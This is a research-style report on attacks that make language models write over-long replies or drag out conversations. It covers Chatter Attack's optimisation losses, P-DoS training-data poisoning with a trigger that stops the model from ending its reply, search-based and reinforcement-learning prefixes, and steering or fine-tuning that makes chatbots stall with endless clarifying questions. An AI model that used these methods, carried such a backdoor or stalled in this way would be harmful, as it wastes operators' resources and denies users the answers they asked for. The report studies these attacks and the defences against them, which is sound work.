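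EOS suppression has a similar problem. The attacker adjusts the prefix to make the model less likely to stop during the replies seen in the search, but a new reply may soon differ from all of them.

The product overstates how hard repetition is, because each repeated greeting makes the next more likely. After the first few, the probability of each further greeting may be much closer to 1 than to 0.9. This may be why LoopLLM did so well with loops. A short target still has an advantage, because the attacker needs to control only the start of the reply.

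Chatter Attack therefore tries to make the model open its reply with a short phrase of doubt, which is meant to keep it questioning its own work. Miao and colleagues wanted a phrase that the model might have written anyway, since it would be harder to get the model to write an unnatural one. They compared eight candidates and found one about adding a twist the most natural, though it expresses doubt only loosely.

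The first of the attack's three losses is low when the phrase is likely:

*L*_doubt = −[log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + … + log *p*(*y*ₘ)]

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the phrase, and each probability depends on the prefix, the question and the earlier tokens of the phrase.

This loss doesn't ensure that the doubt lasts for thousands of tokens. Miao and colleagues noticed that in successful attacks, the model still gave weight to the opening phrase late in the reply, particularly after words like "wait". In failed attacks, it gave the phrase less weight. The researchers added a second loss to increase this weight, although the pattern doesn't prove that the added weight causes the long output.

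The third loss makes the model less certain about each next token. This can lengthen a reply by lowering the probability of EOS where it would normally be high. In the extreme case, a model that chose evenly among 100,000 tokens would pick EOS with a probability of only 0.00001 at each step, though it would write gibberish. The ThinkTrap experiments are consistent with this, since outputs grew longer when token selection was more random.

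In the white-box version, the attacker uses gradients computed from the model's weights to search for a 20-token prefix. The black-box version replaces the gradients with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how well untried prefixes might work and uses it to choose which to try next. As Miao and colleagues describe it, this version still scores a prefix by the probability of the target phrase. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal that probability, so the attacker needs more access than for ThinkTrap or AutoDoS.

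The table shows the average output length in tokens on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems) and MathQA (multiple-choice maths). R1-7B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Problems | No attack | Geiping and colleagues | Engorgio | Chatter, white-box | Chatter, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | GSM8K | 424 | 1,159 | 569 | 13,346 | 7,847 |
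| R1-7B | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 1,354 | 1,525 | 9,578 | 6,661 |
| R1-7B | MathQA | 411 | 539 | 798 | 7,429 | 7,338 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 991 | 829 | 1,450 | 3,298 | 3,150 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 2,600 | 3,965 | 5,303 | 4,800 |
| QwQ-32B | MathQA | 3,956 | 3,159 | 4,980 | 6,915 | 4,812 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 364 | 850 | 1,980 | 1,183 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 390 | 850 | 827 | 1,893 | 2,439 |
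| gpt-oss-20b | MathQA | 113 | 479 | 401 | 911 | 821 |

The headline figure of 31.5 times the normal length comes from the first row. On QwQ-32B, the white-box attack increased length by only 1.7 to 3.3 times, mainly because its normal replies are already long. On MathQA with QwQ-32B, the earlier attack Engorgio did slightly better than the black-box version, although Miao and colleagues write that both versions beat every earlier attack.

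Chatter Attack also led to more wrong answers. R1-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. Miao and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to replies that reached the cap before giving a valid final answer. The model may have reached the right answer with a higher cap, so part of this damage depends on where the operator set it. On MathQA, QwQ-32B wrote about 3,000 extra tokens, but its accuracy fell by only about three percentage points.

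### Training a model not to stop

An attacker who can tamper with training data doesn't need to search for a prompt. In the poisoning attack mentioned earlier, called P-DoS (denial-of-service poisoning), a trigger keeps the model from producing the EOS token. Gao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2024, and Gu and colleagues report that the trigger worked every time.

P-DoS requires access to the training data but not to the finished model's weights. It also avoids the problem of random replies, because training can make the model less likely to stop after the trigger, whatever the reply says. Without the trigger the model can behave normally, so the developer may not notice anything wrong during testing.

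Zhang and colleagues claim that AutoDoS outperforms P-DoS, but they seem to have tested only the P-DoS study's plain requests to count or repeat, described above, on unpoisoned models. Their comparison shows that AutoDoS beats simple requests for long text, but not how it compares with poisoning.

### A benchmark for black-box attacks

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, proposed a common way to measure black-box attacks. Their main measure is the Over-Generation Factor, or OGF:

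OGF = tokens produced / context window

A model's context window is the amount of text, input and output together, that it can normally handle at once. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has a window of 4,096 tokens, so a reply of 8,192 tokens has an OGF of 2. The benchmark also counts stalls, which are replies that reach the cap without an EOS. The stall rate is the share of trials that stall.

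Manu and colleagues built two attacks. The first, EOGen, uses evolutionary search to find inputs of three to seven common English tokens. It gives each input this score:

score = *L* − 2*n* − 5(*B* − *i*)

*L* is the output length, *n* the input length, *B* the cap and *i* the position of EOS. The last term applies only if the output contains an EOS. With a cap of 16,384, a five-token input that produces 10,000 tokens and then an EOS scores about −21,900. A five-token input that never produces an EOS scores 16,374, so the search strongly favors inputs that prevent the model from stopping at all.

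EOGen reached an average OGF of 1.39 on Phi-3, compared with 0.51 for random short inputs and 0.96 for a request to write without end. On the other two models, it did about as well as random inputs, scoring 0.47 against 0.42 on Llama-2-7B and 0.49 against 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder. Manu and colleagues nevertheless write that EOGen beats every baseline on all three models.

The second attack, RL-GOAL, uses reinforcement learning. A small network writes a prefix of up to 64 tokens, receives a reward based mainly on the length of the target's output, and learns which prefixes work. Manu and colleagues trained it on Llama-2-7B and tested it on four models, with 1,000 trials each and a cap of 16,384 tokens.

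| Model | OGF without a prefix | OGF with RL-GOAL | Stall rate without a prefix | Stall rate with RL-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The Phi-3 results, 1.39 for EOGen and 2.70 for RL-GOAL, come from slightly different tests. EOGen's few tokens were the entire input, while RL-GOAL added a longer prefix to an ordinary prompt. But EOGen had searched on Phi-3 itself and RL-GOAL was trained without it, which makes RL-GOAL's result more impressive.

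The cap has a large effect on the average OGF. For Phi-3, the cap equals four context windows, so each stalled trial counts as 4. At a stall rate of 46%, these trials contribute 1.84 of the 2.70 average. A higher cap would probably have produced a higher OGF from the same prefixes. For Pythia, the same cap equals eight windows, so its stall rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

A service that stops at the end of the context window cannot have an OGF above 1. For such a service, the more useful result is that 79.4% of Phi-3's outputs filled at least one context window with RL-GOAL, compared with 16.4% without it.

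Llama-2-13B-chat, which was trained for conversation, never stalled, while Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, often did. ThinkTrap also reports failed attacks on many early models, such as Llama 2, and attributes the failures to the models' inability to write long enough replies. These results suggest that training a model to converse can make it stop reliably, at least if it learns mostly from short replies.

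### Why the multiples can't be compared

Suppose a model has a context window of 128,000 tokens and its normal reply is 400 tokens long, but a 60-token prompt draws a reply of 12,000 tokens. That reply is 30 times the normal length, 200 times the length of the prompt and 0.09 times the context window. Researchers have published all three kinds of ratio, and others.

| Attack | Published ratio | What the researchers divided | Increase over a normal reply |
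|---|---|---|---|
| Chatter Attack | 31.5 | average output by average normal output | 31.5 times |
| Wang and colleagues | 26.1 | longest output by longest normal output | 24.8 times, using averages |
| ReasoningBomb | 286.7 | output by the attacker's prompt | 6 to 7 times |
| AutoDoS | over 250 | time per request on a loaded server by normal time | over 7 times |
| RL-GOAL on Phi-3 | 2.70 | output by context window | 4.1 times |

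ReasoningBomb has the highest published ratio of output to prompt, but its increase over a normal reply is one of the smallest in the table. The ratio might still matter to an attacker who pays for input, because it shows how much work each input token causes.

The AutoDoS figure comes from a server handling many requests at once. The times are almost exactly the inverse of the number of requests completed, so the figure describes lost throughput, not the length of one reply. In the same study, total access time rose 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds.

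Ranking two results by OGF can even reverse their order by reply length. AutoDoS drove GPT-4o to its output cap of 16,384 tokens, but GPT-4o's OGF was only about 0.13 because its context window is about 128,000 tokens. Phi-3's OGF was about 20 times as high, although its longest replies were no longer than GPT-4o's.

Ratios of attacked to normal reply length aren't fully comparable either, because a short normal reply makes the ratio larger. Wang and colleagues' highest ratio is for DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths, where its normal replies averaged 355 tokens. That is suspiciously low, since the same model averaged 343 on school arithmetic and Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618 on the competition problems. If the count left out some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens, the true ratio was much smaller.

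Gu and colleagues recommend comparing each attack with ordinary inputs for the same kind of task, using the same model and settings. Researchers could also report the number of tokens, the cap and the share of replies that reached it, so that readers could work out whichever ratio they needed.

### Which models and which tasks

Most of the chatbots in these tests are no longer their developers' best. Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and other 2024 models. The ThinkTrap team and Wang and colleagues used 2025 models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had released newer flagship models. Manu and colleagues tested only small open models, and say their results may not extend to models with 30 billion parameters or more, or to context windows of 32,000 tokens or more.

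Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. ThinkTrap reached its cap on models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. But newer models may differ in other ways, and their developers have had time to respond since Li and colleagues reported ThinkTrap to all the providers in October 2025.

The Chatter Attack results in the table above come from three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On gpt-oss-20b, the white-box version made the average output about five to eight times as long, but the average stayed under 2,000 tokens on all three sets of problems. QwQ-32B's normal reply to a competition problem is longer than that, so a large relative increase can still leave replies fairly short.

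The tasks are just as narrow. Chatter Attack's tests cover maths, code and exam-style questions, and Wang and colleagues used only maths. Manu and colleagues took their ordinary prompts for EOGen from a set of written instructions. ThinkTrap's inputs contain no task. Zhang and colleagues included medical questions from patients, but only to measure normal replies. None of these teams tested their attacks on Persona-Chat, Empathetic Dialogues or similar conversations, so their results can't show whether somebody chatting about gardening would get a 10,000-token reply.

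## Prolonging a conversation instead of a reply

The attacks described so far lengthen a single reply, so an output cap limits the damage. An attacker can get around the cap by making the chatbot spread one request over many short replies. Coalson, Fang and Hong call this turn amplification in *Asking Forever* (2026). The conversation continues after the chatbot should have dealt with the original request, which stays unfinished.

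In this attack, the chatbot stalls by asking clarifying questions. In one sample conversation, the user asks for three examples of an environmental issue. Falcon3-10B, an open model with 10 billion parameters, asks whether the user has a particular region in mind. The user doesn't, so the model asks about topics, then types of pollution, then countries, industries and government policies. After ten replies, the user still has no list. Each reply is polite, on topic and no longer than a paragraph, so none would look suspicious by itself.

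### The cost of re-sent history

A chatbot doesn't remember earlier turns, so the software sends it the whole conversation again with every new message. Suppose that each user message has *u* tokens and each reply has *a* tokens. At turn *t*, the model reads *t* user messages and *t* − 1 of its own replies. Over *T* turns this adds up to:

total input = *Tu* + (*u* + *a*) *T*(*T* − 1) / 2

With *u* = 50 and *a* = 130, one turn uses 50 input tokens, four turns use 1,280 in total and eight use 5,440. Going from four turns to eight doubles the output but more than quadruples the input. This growth continues until the history fills the context window and the software has to drop or shorten the older text.

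Coalson and colleagues assume that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, based on Anthropic's prices for its Claude models. At that rate, eight turns cost as much as 10,640 input tokens. A direct 300-token answer to the same 50-token question would cost as much as 1,550 input tokens, so the attack multiplies the cost by about 6.9.

Caching lowers this figure because the service stores its work on text it has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. When Anthropic introduced caching, it charged 25% extra for storing text and reported that caching cut the cost of a ten-turn conversation with a long system prompt by 53%.

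In the eight-turn example, 4,130 of the 5,440 input tokens are text that the model has read before. If the service caches conversations this short, charging a tenth of the normal input price for these tokens and 25% extra for the rest would cut the input cost by 62%. The whole conversation would still cost 4.7 times as much as a direct answer, because caching doesn't make the output cheaper. By default, Anthropic keeps cached text for only five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, so a user who takes longer to answer a clarifying question loses the discount.

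### Making a model ask questions

The attack in Coalson and colleagues' study leaves the user's message unchanged and alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to certain behaviors, such as refusing a request. Adding more of such a direction, which they call steering, makes the behavior more likely.

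Researchers usually find a direction by collecting activations when a model shows a behavior and when it doesn't, then subtracting one average from the other. This didn't suit turn amplification, because chatbots rarely stall by default. Coalson and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, write 5,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both a user and an assistant that never finished the task. They then searched for a set of vectors, one for each layer of the target model, that made the stalling replies more likely. The loss has the same form as the one Chatter Attack uses for its phrase of doubt, but it covers all the tokens of a stalling reply. The search also leaves the prompt unchanged and adjusts only the vectors, which the software adds to the activations at the end of the user's message.

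Coalson and colleagues call the vectors universal because the same ones work for every question. They learned the vectors from general requests, but the vectors also made models stall on arithmetic problems. Even without steering, activations in some middle layers of Llama3-8B resembled the vectors more closely in prolonged conversations than in normal ones. This suggests that the model already had some internal representation of the behavior. It doesn't prove that the representation causes the questions, and Coalson and colleagues don't claim to have fully explained the mechanism.

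Steering requires control of the running model. A company that hosts a model for others has this control, and might profit from longer conversations if it bills by use. Other attackers could build this behavior into the weights. Coalson and colleagues did this with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices and adds them to the existing weights. The matrices had 0.03% as many parameters as Llama3-8B, and training them raised the model's average to 7.9 turns on general requests. An attacker could publish such a model for others to download.

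They also changed 25 weights by flipping one bit in each, as an attacker who shares hardware with the victim might do. This had a weaker effect, with Llama3-8B averaging 2.7 turns on general requests and 1.5 on arithmetic. The earlier attack that suppressed EOS needed only one to four flipped bits, so it may be easier to stop a model from ending its reply than to teach it a new way of holding a conversation.

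### Ten turns with a simulated user

Coalson and colleagues tested steering on four open models with 3 to 22 billion parameters. They used 250 requests from Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions, and 250 math problems from GSM8K. Qwen2.5-32B served as both simulated user and judge. After each reply, it judged whether the chatbot had addressed every part of the original request, even if incorrectly. If not, the simulated user replied and the conversation continued, for up to ten turns.

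The table shows averages per conversation for a cooperative user, who simply answers the chatbot's questions. In each cell, the first number is for the normal model and the second is for the steered one.

| Model | Questions | Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alpaca | 1.1 → 7.6 | 444 → 5,989 | 403 → 1,101 |
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 1.1 → 8.5 | 52 → 6,352 | 302 → 1,086 |
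| Falcon3-10B | Alpaca | 1.1 → 7.0 | 46 → 5,003 | 159 → 863 |
| Mistral-22B | Alpaca | 1.1 → 8.1 | 419 → 6,398 | 400 → 1,244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 1.0 → 9.7 | 126 → 9,288 | 302 → 1,344 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 1.0 → 9.6 | 106 → 7,799 | 178 → 1,100 |
| Falcon3-10B | GSM8K | 1.0 → 8.6 | 98 → 7,109 | 293 → 1,077 |
| Mistral-22B | GSM8K | 1.0 → 9.8 | 95 → 10,154 | 249 → 1,592 |

Llama3-8B's replies to Alpaca requests shrank under attack from about 275 tokens each to about 128, so a filter for unusually long replies would not have flagged them.

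A second, insistent user answered the questions but also demanded a complete answer in the very next reply. The steered conversations lasted at least as long with this user in all eight pairings of model and question set. Coalson and colleagues also tried instructing the models to ask questions instead of answering. Insisting then shortened the conversations for three of the four models, and Llama3-8B's average on Alpaca fell from 8.5 turns to 4.4. Steering seems harder for a user to override than a written instruction. But Mistral-22B followed the instruction so closely that it averaged more turns on Alpaca than it did under steering (9.4 against 8.1), so an attacker who can add text to the system prompt may not need access to the model's internals.

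Steering increased the number of turns by up to 9.9 times, input tokens by up to 200.1 times and output tokens by up to 6.4 times. The increase in turns is close to the tenfold maximum for a conversation that normally takes one turn, since conversations were capped at ten. The 200-fold increase in input comes from Mistral-22B on Alpaca with the insistent user, where the average rose from 38 tokens to 7,646. With the cooperative user, the same model's input rose only 15-fold, mainly because its average without steering was 419 tokens instead of 38. A few long conversations could explain the difference between those two starting averages. If four out of 250 ran to ten turns with replies of 500 tokens, they would add almost 400 tokens to the average.

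The averages over all settings are less sensitive to such accidents. On average, attacked conversations had 8.6 times as many turns, 88.2 times as much input and 4.6 times as much output. Coalson and colleagues estimate that this makes a conversation 9.6 times as expensive, apparently assuming that re-sent history is charged at full price.

### What happened to accuracy

GSM8K problems have one right answer, so Coalson and colleagues could check whether the models still solved them.

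| Model | Normal, cooperative user | Steered, cooperative user | Normal, insistent user | Steered, insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.4% | 81.5% | 85.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.0% | 81.8% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Falcon3-10B | 82.8% | 89.9% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-22B | 92.4% | 88.6% | 92.4% | 87.2% |

They conclude that the attack largely preserves correctness, but they switched the steering off after nine turns so that the model could answer in the tenth. The figures therefore mostly measure how well a model solves the problem once the attack has ended. The fine-tuned models, whose behavior was not switched off, gave at most four usable answers to the 250 problems.

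The accuracy figures also leave out conversations that never reached an answer. Mistral-22B scored 100% when instructed to ask questions, but its conversations averaged 9.6 turns out of a maximum of ten, so it probably gave very few answers that counted. Similar exclusions may explain why Falcon3-10B seemed to get better at arithmetic under attack.

The stalling can continue after the steering is switched off. In the conversation about environmental issues, Falcon3-10B's tenth reply was another round of questions. The nine such rounds already in the history may have made a tenth the most likely continuation, much as in a repetition loop.

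### Users who give up

The simulated user answers every question and never leaves. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a model's tendency to prolong a conversation and don't predict whether real people would keep replying. Whether people keep replying greatly affects the cost, because the later turns are the most expensive.

Suppose a user has the same chance *q* of giving up after each clarifying question, and the conversation lasts at most ten turns. The average number of turns is then given by the formula for reply length from the start of this report, with *q* in place of the stop probability. The table uses the same message lengths and prices as before, without caching, and compares the cost with that of a direct 300-token answer.

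| Chance of giving up after each question | Average turns | Average input tokens | Average output tokens | Cost relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8,600 | 1,300 | 9.7 times |
| 10% | 6.5 | 4,601 | 847 | 5.7 times |
| 25% | 3.8 | 1,822 | 491 | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 2.0 | 456 | 260 | 1.1 times |

If half of users leave after each question, the chatbot writes less than it would in a single proper answer, and the operator's bill barely changes unless users come back and try again. The attack would still do harm, since nobody gets what they asked for.

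The judge may also have kept some conversations going too long. For example, in its second reply about environmental issues, Falcon3-10B mentions climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution as topics the user might be curious about. Many people would have taken these three examples as the answer and ended the conversation.

Coalson and colleagues mention that AI agents could get stuck in a loop of clarifying questions, but they didn't test this. The assumption that the user never gives up is more realistic in that setting, because a program is less likely than a person to end a long conversation.

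### When a question is worth asking

Clarifying questions are often useful. Laban and Hayashi found that models did worse when they attempted an answer before receiving the whole request. But stalling is easy to recognize in Coalson and colleagues' tests because the requests rarely needed clarification. An arithmetic problem contains all the necessary numbers, and a request for three environmental issues can be answered with any three.

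Real requests can be ambiguous, and then the number of turns doesn't show whether a model is stalling. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark for such cases. Each request has a hidden intended meaning, which the model can find out by asking. The benchmark measures how much value the model loses relative to a reference policy for when to ask and when to answer. A model can lose value by asking an unhelpful question or by continuing to ask once the meaning is clear. A measure like this could separate a tampered model's helpful questions from those that only added turns.

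### Long conversations without an attacker

Chatbots also prolong conversations without being tampered with. According to Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025), Lila Shroff of *The Atlantic* found that ChatGPT kept offering her headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. This differs from turn amplification because a chatbot can make such offers after it has answered the question. Coalson and colleagues' judge would have ended the conversation at the answer and not counted anything after it.

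The other party can also be the one that keeps things going. Howell, in *LLM Chatbots Vulnerable to Simple Bot Manipulation*, recounts a 2024 experiment, apparently first published elsewhere, in which four very simple programs each exchanged 1,000 messages with Llama 3.1 8B:

- One asked the same question about cheeseburgers every time. Within 20 exchanges, Llama was repeating a single word, and it later returned empty replies and errors.
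- One sent random passages from *Star Trek* scripts. Llama gave 1,000 different replies.
- One filled question templates with random words, some of them taken from Llama's last reply. Llama again replied differently each time, even when the question made no sense.
- One picked a random part of Llama's last reply and asked what it meant. Llama kept answering, but some replies repeated after about 700 exchanges.

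The last program reverses the roles in turn amplification. The user endlessly asks for clarification, and the chatbot supplies it. A model can end a reply with EOS, but in a setup like this it has no way to end the conversation. It responds to each new message for as long as the software passes messages on.

Llama took between 50,000 and six million times as long to produce a message as the programs did. The ratios are large mainly because picking a line from a file takes almost no time, and any script that sends prepared text would have the same advantage. Howell sees a possible risk of denial of service but notes much simpler ways to overwhelm an online application. The experiment used one small model on a laptop, so it doesn't show how long a commercial service would let such a conversation run.

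## What over-long output does to users, operators and safety

An over-long reply takes computing time away from other people's requests, raises someone's bill and gives the reader more to read. Anyone can calculate the added cost from a price list. Researchers have measured the effect on other requests but have hardly studied the effect on readers.

### How long replies delay everyone else

Imagine a service that can write eight replies at once, each at 75 tokens a second. An ordinary reply of 450 tokens takes 6 seconds, so the service can handle 80 requests a minute. Now suppose that 5% of requests draw replies of 12,000 tokens, which take 160 seconds each. The average time per reply becomes

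0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 160 = 13.7 seconds

and capacity falls to about 35 requests a minute. Only one reply in twenty is long, but the long ones use 58% of the computing time. An attacker who sent three such requests a minute would create enough work to keep all eight places busy. Plenty of ordinary users send messages faster than that.

Whether anybody notices depends on how busy the service already was. The table shows the approximate average wait before a reply starts, calculated from the mean and variance of the reply times. It assumes that requests arrive at random and the service takes them in order.

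| Requests per minute, including long ones | Average wait, ordinary replies only | Capacity needed with 5% long replies | Average wait with 5% long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.1 seconds | 57% | under 2 seconds |
| 30 | under 0.1 seconds | 86% | roughly 25 seconds |
| 50 | 0.2 seconds | 143% | keeps growing |

At 20 requests a minute, spare capacity handles most of the extra work. At 30, the service can still answer everybody, but ordinary requests wait behind long ones. At 50, requests arrive faster than the service can finish them, and after ten minutes about 150 people are waiting.

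Gu and colleagues report measurements of the same effect from GateDrain, an attack that makes devices pass more of their work to a shared cloud service. The attack raised demand on the service only 2.16-fold, but when the service was already near capacity, other users' 99th-percentile delay (the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) rose 2.26- to 12.8-fold, depending on how requests arrived. The attack didn't involve chatbots, but a queue behaves the same way whatever the work is.

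Chatbot servers process many replies together, and each unfinished reply occupies memory, called the KV cache, that grows with the text. When this memory runs out, the server interrupts some replies and keeps new requests waiting. Fill and Squeeze, a study cited by Gu and colleagues, found that longer output by itself did less harm than direct pressure on the memory and on the scheduler, the software that decides which request to process next. Reply length is therefore an imperfect guide to the delay for other customers. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring that delay directly, along with the number of useful requests the service still completes.

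### When a slower model becomes a failed service

A model can become much slower without causing the service around it to fail. Gu and colleagues describe the difference with a simple formula. Let *T* be the normal time for a whole response, *f* the share of that time spent in the stage under attack, and *A* the factor by which the attack slows that stage. The whole response then takes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long as normal. If a response is useless after a deadline *D*, the attack causes a failure only when

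*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

For example, if an assistant searches documents for 4 seconds and then writes for 6, *T* is 10 and *f* is 0.6. If the application times out after 60 seconds, an attack must make the writing stage more than 9.3 times as long to trigger the timeout. A 1.7-fold increase, like the one DGSlow caused in DialoGPT, would lengthen the response time from 10 seconds to about 14. A 12,000-token reply would take 164 seconds in total and exceed the limit.

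The formula covers one request on an otherwise idle system. On a busy system, a reply can make other users' replies late even if it meets its own deadline.

A deadline or an output cap can also mean that the reply arrives incomplete or not at all, instead of late. Gu and colleagues cite AESOP, an attack on a system of several connected models, as the clearest example. With protections such as limits on the amount of waiting data, either that system's throughput collapsed or it discarded 96.7% of its data.

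Some applications might then show an apology, while others might switch to a smaller model or automatically resend the request. Retries could be the worst of these responses, because each one may start another long reply while people are still waiting for the first.

### Bills and the risk OWASP calls unbounded consumption

Many companies build their chatbots on a model rented from another company that charges by the token. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a 450-token reply costs 0.45 cents and a 12,000-token reply costs 12 cents. If the chatbot's customers pay a flat $20 a month, a customer who gets 167 of the longer replies in a month, or between five and six a day, uses up the whole fee.

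The attack multiplies the cost of a reply by 27, but a single reply is still cheap. An attacker would need about 8,300 of these long replies to add $1,000 to the bill. A company that runs the model on its own hardware would not pay this charge, but it would lose capacity and might have to buy more machines.

Security specialists call an attempt to run up such bills "denial of wallet". OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists it as an example of unbounded consumption, a weakness that lets users run a model excessively and without control. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, and it ranks this one tenth among those facing applications built on language models. Its closest example to an over-length attack is the resource-intensive query, a request designed to be unusually demanding. The category also includes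 floods of ordinary requests and attempts to copy a model by collecting large numbers of its replies.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that unbounded consumption rose to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list, and attributes the rise to the resources and costs of dealing with the problem. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, gives the same ranking and adds that OWASP now puts more emphasis on the gap between an attack's cost to the attacker and its cost to the victim. Models that write reasoning tokens widen this gap.

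The new ranking is weak evidence that over-length attacks have become more common. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents when it drew up the list, but according to Invicti, the experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The 2026 entry also covers stolen credentials, so its rise could reflect concern about theft as much as about overly long replies.

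### How NIST classifies these attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, using one scheme for predictive AI, which produces labels and forecasts, and another for generative AI, which includes chatbots. The predictive scheme lists "energy-latency attacks" under the goal of availability breakdown, where the generative scheme lists "increased computation".

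Both schemes define an availability breakdown as an attempt to disrupt other users' or processes' access to a system. Read strictly, this definition excludes a long reply that delays only the attacker, or one that raises the operator's bill without disrupting anyone else's service. OWASP's category covers financial loss, so it includes the second case.

The replies DGSlow causes are too short to disrupt a service, so the attack fits better under what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system perform badly at its intended task. The goals of disrupting a service and making it perform badly can overlap. NIST lists instructions planted in documents under several goals, because an attacker can use them to slow a chatbot down, mislead it or extract private information.

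### The person waiting for an answer

Most chatbots display text as they write it, so a long visible reply doesn't delay the first sentence, but hidden reasoning does. If the 12,000 tokens in the earlier example were reasoning tokens, the user would see no answer for 160 seconds. Gu and colleagues call an interactive assistant that takes 30 seconds to begin responding "unusable", but give no measurements to support this threshold. People would probably wait longer for a research report than for a dinner suggestion.

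Reading a long reply can take much longer than waiting for it. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, and many adults read around 240 words a minute, so a 450-token reply would take about a minute and a half to read and a 12,000-token reply more than 37 minutes. Most people would not finish the longer reply. They would skim, give up or ask again, and might miss something important.

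The damage depends on where the important part of the reply is. A reader can ignore the excess if the answer comes first. If the answer comes last, an impatient reader may never reach it, and the output cap may cut it off, as Miao and colleagues found with R1-7B's replies to maths problems. Where reasoning tokens count towards the cap, a model could reach it before writing any visible text.

A missing conclusion could do more harm in a medical conversation than in a maths exercise. Someone might ask whether they can take a cold remedy with the painkiller they took an hour ago. A long reply could explain how each product works before warning that both contain the same drug. Someone who stopped reading halfway, or whose reply was cut off at the length limit, would miss the warning, and the part they saw might sound reassuring.

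Emotional-support chats carry a similar risk. Someone in immediate danger may need a phone number or a direct question about whether they are safe, and could miss either among paragraphs of general sympathy. A delay of several minutes could also make them leave. These harms are plausible, but the attack studies don't measure them. Even DGSlow's longest replies on Empathetic Dialogues took only seven or eight seconds to read on average.

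A fairly simple experiment could fill part of this gap. Researchers could give volunteers normal and over-long replies to the same medical question, then record how often they found the urgent instruction and how long it took. Both versions would have to contain the instruction, so that the experiment measured the effect of extra length and not of a change in the advice.

Such an experiment wouldn't show how likely the harm is in practice, because an attacker would first need access to the patient's conversation.

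### When repetition exposes training data

Asking a chatbot to repeat something endlessly can also expose private data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that such requests could make ChatGPT stop repeating and write unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries, and some of the copied text included personal contact details.

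The leak began when the chatbot stopped repeating a single word and started producing copied text. A chatbot that repeats one word until it reaches the length cap wastes computing time but reveals nothing. Length made the leak worse because it left room for copied text after the repetition ended. A lower cap would have reduced the amount leaked in each reply, though an attacker could have made up for this by sending more requests.

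Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem before publishing. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to respond to such requests with a warning that they might violate its terms of use. Blocking these requests stops one way of reaching the memorized text but leaves the text in the model. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced with much newer models, so it doesn't show whether current models leak in the same way.

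NIST classifies the extraction of training data as a privacy compromise. A request for repetition could therefore count as a privacy attack if it exposed training data, and also as an availability attack if it slowed the service for others.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Little public evidence shows that criminals use over-length attacks. Bitsight, a cybersecurity company, uses the term "token torching" for using malicious prompts to exhaust a company's tokens. As of July 2026, it had not seen a confirmed case, according to IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*. Its researcher Emma Stevens found 275 results on hidden parts of the internet in which people claimed to have done it or discussed how they might, but she saw no proof of the claims.

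No case has been confirmed, but some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because each request may look harmless and a company that receives a large bill may blame heavy use. But the attack also offers criminals no obvious profit. Stevens suggests that they might use it as a nuisance or a distraction, since a security team investigating missing tokens has less time to notice stolen passwords.

Forcepoint, another security company, simulated an attack on a research agent, a program that uses a model to look things up and follow leads. According to SC Media, a poisoned source kept giving the agent more related topics to look up. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls to its search tool at a simulated cost of $10. With limits on calls and depth, and an automatic stop, it made one call at a cost of 2 cents.

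Those amounts follow directly from Forcepoint's decisions to stop the test at 500 calls and assume a price of 2 cents per call. The simulation suggests that an agent without limits may keep following leads, but it can't show what a real attack would cost. The test used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world.

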